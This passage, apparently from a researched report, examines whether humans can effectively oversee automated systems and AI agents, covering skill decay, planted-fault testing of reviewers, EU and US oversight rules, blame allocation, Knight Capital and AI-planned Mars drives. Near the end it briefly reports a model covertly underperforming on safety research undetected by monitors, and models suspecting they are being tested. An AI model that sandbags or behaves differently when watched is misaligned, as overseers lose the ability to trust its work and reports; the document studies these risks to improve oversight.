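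Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors working unaided were now missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

The fall is real, but its cause is less certain. The doctors' patients or workload may have changed over the same months. The rate in examinations done with AI during that period was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, although the AI was supposed to raise it. This suggests that something besides lost skill contributed. Doctors who had got used to the highlighting may also have searched less carefully when it was off, a habit they could reverse quickly. A stronger study would assign some doctors to work without AI throughout and test everyone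 on the same recorded examinations.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, removing different parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade, but these results suggest that well-learned movements last longer than the reasoning that tells a person when to use them. Because the researchers did not test the pilots before they began using automation, the study shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined.

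For programmers, the best measurement so far is of how AI assistance affects learning. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior developers complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Half of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could have been chance. But these developers failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, and an experienced programmer who already knows the library may be affected much less.

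Other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own reports that they find it hard to stay engaged, and a study in which people who wrote essays with an AI model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Neither measures whether those people later did worse at catching a machine's mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that AI is changing expert work within months, whereas the calculator took a generation to dull mental arithmetic. It cites one coding test on which the best systems went from solving under 5% of the problems in 2023 to well over 90% in a later version of the test. These scores measure the machines' improvement, not any decline in their supervisors' skills. Such a decline is a reasonable worry, but it has not yet been measured.

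### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reliable oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject, and that extended use of AI erodes all three. Because the user of an agent is also its supervisor, extended use makes that person less able to supervise it.

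Mitchell and colleagues add a possible mechanism that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI models on people's approval. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour plans that are confident and easy to skim. Users would then scrutinise plans even less, making the next round of approvals worse. Each link is plausible, and other research has found that people prefer models that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues have not observed the whole cycle in a deployed agent.

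The thesis also conflates using AI to do a task with supervising it. Most of the studies concern use, and few followed people whose job was supervision. Supervision can be active. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in controlling the plant and thinking about it. A developer who reads an agent's changes closely, and fixes some of them by hand, may keep most of their skill or even learn something. The narrower claim that passive oversight degrades the overseer would be easier to defend.

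Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a clear log is no use to someone who is too tired to read it or no longer knows what a correct result looks like.

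### Ways to stay able

Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask developers to build agents that help people think, and ask the organisations that use agents to protect their staff's skills and attention. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise address their recommendations to builders and deployers instead of leaving the burden on users. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures but test none of them, so evidence on whether they work has to come from elsewhere.

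Regular manual work is the oldest proposal. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues want users to occasionally do their underlying task without AI. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people were better at catching the automation's failures after temporarily taking a task back from it. This supports part of the proposal, but it concerns attention within a session and doesn't show how much practice maintains a skill over years.

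Practice also adds more time as machines improve. If a job takes an hour with an agent and three hours by hand, doing one job in ten by hand raises the total for ten jobs from 10 hours to 12. If a better agent takes only 20 minutes a job, the same practice raises the total from 3.3 hours to 6. A manager who accepted the first increase may well refuse the second, just when the developer is getting less practice from ordinary work.

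Simulators let operators practise without losing production. In the driving studies, people's second takeover was a full second faster than their first, a large gain from a single rehearsal. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, often in the same scenario, so the result is weak evidence about a driver whose last rehearsal was a year ago. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that fast reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so training for unforeseen faults has to teach general ways of solving problems. A team that uses coding agents could break a copy of its own system and have a developer repair it without the agent.

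Rotation and breaks deal with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and dividing long sessions among several supervisors. The old finding that people watching for rare signals get worse within half an hour is a good reason to try this. But it doesn't establish the right interval for someone supervising an agent, and after each handover the next person has to work out the state of the job from scratch. Fixed breaks have the advantage of not relying on a person who may be too tired to notice that they need one.

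Researchers have more directly tested deliberate pauses, which make people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by having them record their own view first or wait before seeing the suggestion. In a 2021 experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that these pauses reduced overreliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked the pauses less. The decisions were short and separate, so the experiment doesn't show whether pauses would still make people think after dozens of them in one afternoon.

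A pause can become routine. Bainbridge pointed out that plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but that people can copy numbers without taking them in. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) similarly argue that any of the human factors profession's standard remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can add to the problem it was meant to reduce. A compulsory question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" helps only while people still answer it honestly.

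Displays can shorten the second step of a takeover, understanding what is going on. In the review of 51 driving studies, head-up displays, which project information onto the driver's view of the road, were associated with 14.8% shorter takeover times. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, warnings that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers faster, although they might still lead to a better manoeuvre. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest presenting a completed unit of work as one set of changes, so that a reviewer sees related actions together. Bainbridge raised a problem that designers have not yet resolved. People remember information better when they have had to work on it, so a display that makes everything obvious may help the operator respond faster now but learn less for the next takeover.

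### The case for deferring to the machine

All these measures assume that it is worth keeping people able to take over. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026), the most serious challenge to Mitchell and colleagues, accepts their account of human weakness but draws the opposite conclusion. Himmelreich argues that people who get advice from AI mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the advice just when it would help them most. On this view, someone who knows this about themselves should commit in advance to following the machine, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

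The test of permission prompts in Claude Code provides some support for this, since adding a person to the automated check stopped hardly any additional dangerous commands. If a person's overrides are wrong more often than right, training and rest may only make that person as good as the machine already is, at great expense.

The argument for deferring to the machine works best for a long series of similar decisions, where someone can count how often the person and the machine were each right. It is weaker in situations unlike those decisions, because the record that justified deferring no longer applies. Someone then has to recognise that the situation is new, which a person who has deferred for years will be badly placed to do. Himmelreich is writing about systems that advise, where there is usually time for a second opinion if the advice is bad, but there may not be time for one when an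 agent acts.

The Tempe crash partly supports each side. Deferring to Uber's software would not have saved Herzberg, because the software failed, and an attentive person could probably have stopped the car. But Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which was a better backup than the safety driver. It was independent enough of Uber's software to catch the error and fast enough to act on it, and it would have worked as well on the driver's seventy-fourth trip as on the first.

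## Testing the supervision and assigning responsibility for it

An organisation that relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes can test that person by planting harmless faults in normal work, without announcing them, and counting how many the person catches. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. Other organisations often rely on weaker evidence, such as approval rates and signed logs.

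### Why an approval rate or a signed log proves little

An approval rate doesn't show how well a reviewer judges requests, because one who refuses the worst 3% and one who refuses 3% at random both approve 97%. A signed log shows which account approved an action and when, but not whether the person using it read the request or would have refused a dangerous one. Investigators need logs after an accident, and logs can also reveal careless supervision, such as approving a 300-line change after two seconds, though a slow approval isn't necessarily careful. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that companies preparing for the EU's AI Act often offer even weaker evidence, treating an organisational chart as sufficient to demonstrate human oversight.

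### How to plant a fault

A company could test the developers who approve its coding agent's commands by having the software replace the real command on the screen with a dangerous one, such as deleting the customer database, in about one of every hundred requests. The software records a miss if the developer approves the planted command and a catch if the developer refuses it. It never runs the planted command, and after either response it reveals the test and shows the original request. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people also used planted commands, but in sessions set up for a study rather than during the participants' own work.

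The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because a developer who refuses everything catches every planted fault. The company also has to count false interventions, in which the developer stopped something safe. To find these, someone has to investigate a sample of the refusals.

The operator's time to act matters whenever a fault must be stopped by a deadline to prevent harm. If an operator stops 50 of 60 planted faults, but stops 20 of those after the time budget has run out, the useful catch rate is 50% rather than 83%.

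To test the operator and the machine together, the company has to insert faults before any automatic check. Suppose the check stops 90 of 100 planted faults and the operator stops 4 of the remaining 10, for a combined rate of 94%. If the company had tested the operator separately, on easy faults that the check would have caught anyway, it might have measured a catch rate of 80% and expected a combined rate of 98%.

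The test also has to stay harmless when the operator responds to it. A simulated leak on a control room display could lead the crew to shut down a real plant, so the software has to intercept the shutdown command. If that isn't possible, the test should be run in a simulator.

### Threat images in airport baggage

Most baggage screeners will never see a real bomb at work. Threat image projection gives them practice by inserting stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the pictures of passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that a screener who doesn't respond within a set time gets a message about the missed image. A screener who raises the alarm learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray image of the bag again with the projection removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

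In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of results from a European airport, covering nearly 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of bag images. To find out whether these results predict how well screeners detect real objects, Buser and colleagues compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get prohibited items past the checkpoint in their baggage.

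Screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. Screeners whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a covert item, roughly the difference between 79% and 85%. Planted images can therefore help an airport identify its weaker screeners, but the catch rate on them overstates how many real threats screeners would catch.

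Some planted images are easy to spot because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images from a large European airport. About one planted threat in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle in a tray where everything else was straight. They estimate that removing such poorly aligned images would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Artificial-looking images were much more common among loose items in a tray (about 45%) than in bags (about 7%), so airports can avoid many of them by choosing where to insert the threats. A company that tests developers has a similar problem if its planted commands are unrelated to the agent's task.

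Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because the system counted all rejected bags together, including those rejected for too much liquid. A high catch rate may therefore partly reflect screeners' readiness to reject bags rather than their skill.

### How many planted faults are enough

If a reviewer misses each planted fault with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of catching all n is (1 − m)ⁿ. A reviewer who misses 5% of faults has a 4.85% chance of catching all 59 in a set of 59 (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485), and a reviewer who misses more has a smaller chance. Someone who catches all 59 has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. With 58 faults the chance is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% that this confidence level allows.

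For any miss rate m, the number needed without a miss is:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − m)

Showing a miss rate below m takes about 3/m faults without a miss when m is small. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the number is 2,995. It rises if the test allows misses, and the company has to decide how many to allow before the test starts.

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
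|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good reviewers often fail a small test. Someone who misses only 2% of faults has a 30% chance of catching all 59 faults and a 55% chance of passing the longer test, which has 124 faults and allows two misses. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a person's miss rate is above 5%.

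If a developer answers 200 requests a day and one in a hundred contains a planted fault, it takes 30 working days for them to see 59 planted faults. Giving one planted fault to each of 59 developers takes a day, but this measures the group's average and could hide one person who misses half of all faults.

Comparing individuals takes many results per person. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation between them that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. With about 100 images per screener, reliability was around 0.7 as long as the average catch rate stayed below 90%. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, but 324 in the last six months of the study, when most screeners scored so well that their results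 hardly differed. About four-fifths had seen fewer images than that. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

### Rare faults, knowing reviewers and other sites

Testing operators on real faults would take too long. At one every 50 hours, 59 faults take 2,950 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work, and nobody may ever discover the ones the operator missed. Planting faults solves both problems but makes faults more frequent. If one command in 5,000 is dangerous and the company plants a dangerous one in every hundred, developers see about 50 planted commands for each real one. People detect frequent targets better than rare ones, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

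A permanent test is hard to keep secret, and the airport's screeners knew about theirs. Knowing does little harm if they can't tell planted threats from real ones, but they may learn to recognise images they have seen before. The airport had about 1,000 threat images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% a year. Catch rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise came from better skills rather than familiarity with the images.

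Knowing about the test can also make people careless. Screeners who only encounter threats as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. Developers might start to treat every alarming command as a harmless test. Covert tests with real objects help airports counter this. A software team could similarly have a colleague submit a flawed change through normal review.

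A result from one site may not apply to another. Even within the same airport, the odds of catching a covert item were nearly four times as high at the transfer checkpoint as at the comparison checkpoint, after allowing for the item's type and difficulty and the machine. The hardest items had almost 90% lower odds of detection than the easiest. An organisation therefore needs to repeat the test at each site and whenever the software or the display changes. Each test still covers only the kinds of fault that the testers planted.

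### What the EU's AI Act requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which has five paragraphs:

1. Makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse.
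3. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker builds them in where that is technically feasible, specifies measures for the user organisation, or does both.
4. The system must enable its overseers, as appropriate, to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.
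5. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the user organisation acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Some of these provisions correspond to known weaknesses of supervision. The "safe state" in paragraph 4 matters when someone interrupts an agent halfway through moving customer records. But being aware of automation bias doesn't stop people from having it, and a stop button can't prevent harm that happens faster than someone can press it. The two-person rule works best if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches will be confirmed by both. If the same misleading photograph fools both, the second reviewer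 adds little.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

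The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for the organisation that uses a system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Neither article specifies a test of the overseer or a minimum catch rate. The 2026 amendments also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now support staff in learning about it but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A regulator could still interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring evidence that oversight works. EU aviation rules already go further by requiring extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on planted images.

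### What the US weapons directive requires

Current US policy on autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon but can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use it. On this reading, a commander could satisfy the requirement by choosing the area and time of an attack, without approving each target.

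Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The phrase may also become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in a draft defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

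The directive is more specific about the machine and requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. This seems to fit a Patriot battery in automatic mode, where the operator has very little time to intervene. Exempt systems still need realistic testing, which could include planting false targets to see whether the crew holds fire. But the phrase about human judgment doesn't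 specify a catch rate or minimum decision time for the crew.

| Who has the duty | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Make effective oversight possible, and specify measures for the user organisation | Allow for human judgment, test the weapon realistically and make its controls understandable |
| The user organisation | Assign competent people, monitor the system and keep logs | Provide adequate training and procedures, and review them periodically |
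| The individual | None stated | Use the weapon with appropriate care, within the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |

In the US case, the military departments are responsible for both development and use, so the first two rows largely concern the same organisations.

### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it. Wilson and colleagues draw on this argument to criticize humanwashing, and quote Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for harm.

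For example, suppose an agency's staff wrongly reject 5% of benefit claims, and a new algorithm would wrongly reject 10%. The agency would not use the algorithm alone, but it gets permission to use it by promising that staff will review every rejection. If the reviewers catch a fifth of the mistakes, 8% of claims are still wrongly rejected. The review corrects some errors, but claimants are worse off than under the old process, which the agency would have kept without the promise of review.

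Defenders of oversight rules reply that human review is only one of several safeguards. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems are applied, so oversight shouldn't excuse a system that fails them. A reviewer can also consider circumstances that the algorithm has no data on, and a claimant can appeal to a person. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that human control makes responsibility traceable. In their view, control is meaningful only if people understand the system and can intervene effectively, so merely signing off on its output wouldn't qualify.

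This answers the claim that oversight is useless in principle, but not Green's objection to relying on it without evidence. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it. Planted faults could supply part of that evidence. In the benefits example, they would have revealed the 20% catch rate before the agency relied on its reviewers, but not whether the agency should use an algorithm for that purpose at all.

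### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over the system, while the technology and its makers keep their reputations. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

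The criminal case over Uber's crash in Tempe fits this description in part. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had no say in the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to have one person in the car. But she had some control, because she had a brake pedal and time to use it.

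The accident investigators assigned responsibility more widely. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. Investigators of the other accidents described earlier also looked beyond the crew. The British inquiry into the Tornado shoot-down cited the Patriot's classification of the aircraft and the crew's training, and the NTSB criticised Boeing's documentation in its report on the Asiana crash.

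Civil courts can divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer by percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had looked away to find a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

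If there is no operator nearby, the company is more likely to face the consequences. After a driverless Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's permits. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report about the crash.

These few cases suggest that Elish's idea describes criminal prosecutions better than accident investigations or civil trials. This may be because prosecutors have to prove a specific offence, which is easier when one person looked at a phone than when many people made design decisions over several years. Investigators, by contrast, look for ways to prevent the next accident.

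Results from planted faults could help courts judge what an operator could reasonably have done. If 90 of 100 trained operators missed the same fault under the same conditions, the organisation had little reason to rely on another operator to catch it. Missing a fault that 95 of 100 caught would be harder to excuse. The records would also show whether managers knew the catch rate was low and still relied on human review, which could shift responsibility towards them.

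## When intermittent supervision fails and what can replace it

An organisation that finds its operators missing too many planted faults can train them better or redesign their displays. Neither remedy helps if a machine does damage before anyone can work out the cause. Both are also much less useful when the machine writes its own plans, does the job better than the person checking it, or produces more records than people can read.

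### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault ran for 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what went wrong in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

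In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers processed the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading because the counter could no longer stop it.

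The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

In the 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from.

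The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. The trouble came from the server that lacked the new code, but the code was a natural suspect on its first day. In one attempted repair, the team removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and flagged orders then set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault if they were willing to hold up customers' orders, but the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do it. A better display would have been only a partial remedy, because at the average rate, a team that understood the fault within five minutes would still have lost about $50 million.

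### When the machine writes the plan

People had written all of Knight's instructions, even if they had forgotten some of them. AI models now write instructions too, including those for the Perseverance rover's test drives on Mars. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, which operates the rover, confirms that it drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. Anthropic's model Claude chose the waypoints using orbital images and slope data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

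According to JPL's summary, the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's account describes more human involvement. Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover, ran its commands through the usual simulation, and made minor changes to the route. The drivers split the route more precisely in one narrow corridor because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

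The drivers could improve the plan because they had evidence the planner lacked and enough time to use it. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time, but by Bainbridge's argument, drivers who mostly check routes may gradually become worse at drawing them.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that an AI "leads" when it can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. In February, Claude led less than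 1% of the work.

Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Because both are versions of Claude, they may share a mistaken idea of what leading involves, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a more limited role. According to a summary on the website Globaia, it found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check their reasoning.

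People usually delegate the details first. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. In a separate study, agents also designed the experiments. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were asked to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* notes that people still defined the problem and the scoring criteria.

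The person's remaining instruction is therefore short but has large consequences. If the score rewards the wrong thing, the agents may pursue it through hundreds of experiments, much as SUPERMAN's program would report a rusted valve as open because the handle resisted. A person who only sets the score may see only that it is rising, without the many chances to notice the mistake that come from designing each experiment.

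### When the machine is better than its operator

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can make the result worse. In the review mentioned earlier, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Wilson and colleagues point out that adding a person lowered performance where the AI alone outperformed people, but that the combination did better than either where the AI did not.

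Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI system's wrong answers but also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If a is the system's accuracy, the accuracy after review is:

A = 0.95a + 0.4(1 − a)

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. A reviewer who still corrected 40% of the 99% system's mistakes would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 250 to improve on it. Real reviewers may learn to defer more to a better system, but they may then correct fewer of its mistakes.

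The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, as average accuracy does. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer can only refuse them. At the same rates, the reviewer stops 4 harmful actions and wrongly refuses about 50 safe ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful action does more damage than about 12 unnecessary refusals, as deleting a database easily does. The meta-analysis is therefore a strong argument against routinely letting people overrule a more accurate system, but a weaker one against giving them a veto over rare, disastrous actions.

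Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's language models. In a later trial with 50 doctors, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those with conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 helped the doctors little, even though the model alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group.

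The number of tasks where human involvement makes the result worse may be growing. The Next Web reports on an Anthropic experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Even at 64%, the researcher's view is worth having in many cases, provided someone can tell which cases those are.

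### More records than anyone can read

When a supervisor can't follow agents' work as it happens, reading all of it afterwards may not be practical either. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Reading each decision for five seconds would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 8,000 people.

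The record may also mislead its readers. OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that automated monitors mostly missed this (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that a new model nearly always considered that it might be in a test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

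### Limits and automatic stops

Designers can replace some or all of the operator's moment-by-moment work in several ways, each of which leaves people with different decisions.

| Replacement | What people still decide | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fixed in advance | What the machine may never do, and who can change that | Stockbroking, coding agents |
| Automatic stops | What triggers a stop, and when to restart | Stock exchanges, industrial plants |
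| Reversible actions | How long to keep a way back, and when to make a change final | Software development |
| Automated checks with human audit | What the check looks for, and which cases to read | AI companies' own agents |
| Slower operation | The pace, and the conditions for raising it | Trading pauses, proposals for AI development |
| No automation | The action itself | Sensitive changes, messages to other people |

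A limit makes software refuse any action outside a boundary, whatever the reason for the action. The boundary has to match the kind of harm. Knight's price limit blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market price. It didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, and it would have let through unwanted orders at normal prices anyway. The problem was the number of orders. Power Peg made nearly 19,000 trades per customer order, so even a generous limit on that ratio would have caught it. The SEC suggested a similar control that would compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

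Limits are dependable for the actions they cover because they involve no judgement at the time, but they can't block harm that nobody foresaw or harm that results when many permitted actions combine. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about companies that use Claude Code, Vorwerck (2026) describes how engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. The automated classifier judges only the remaining commands.

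An automatic stop halts the whole machine when a measurement crosses a threshold. If Knight's unwanted positions built up at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. If software had cut off the router two seconds after that, Knight would have held about $7 million of unwanted shares and, at the same rate of loss, lost about half a million dollars. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router. The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset capital limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

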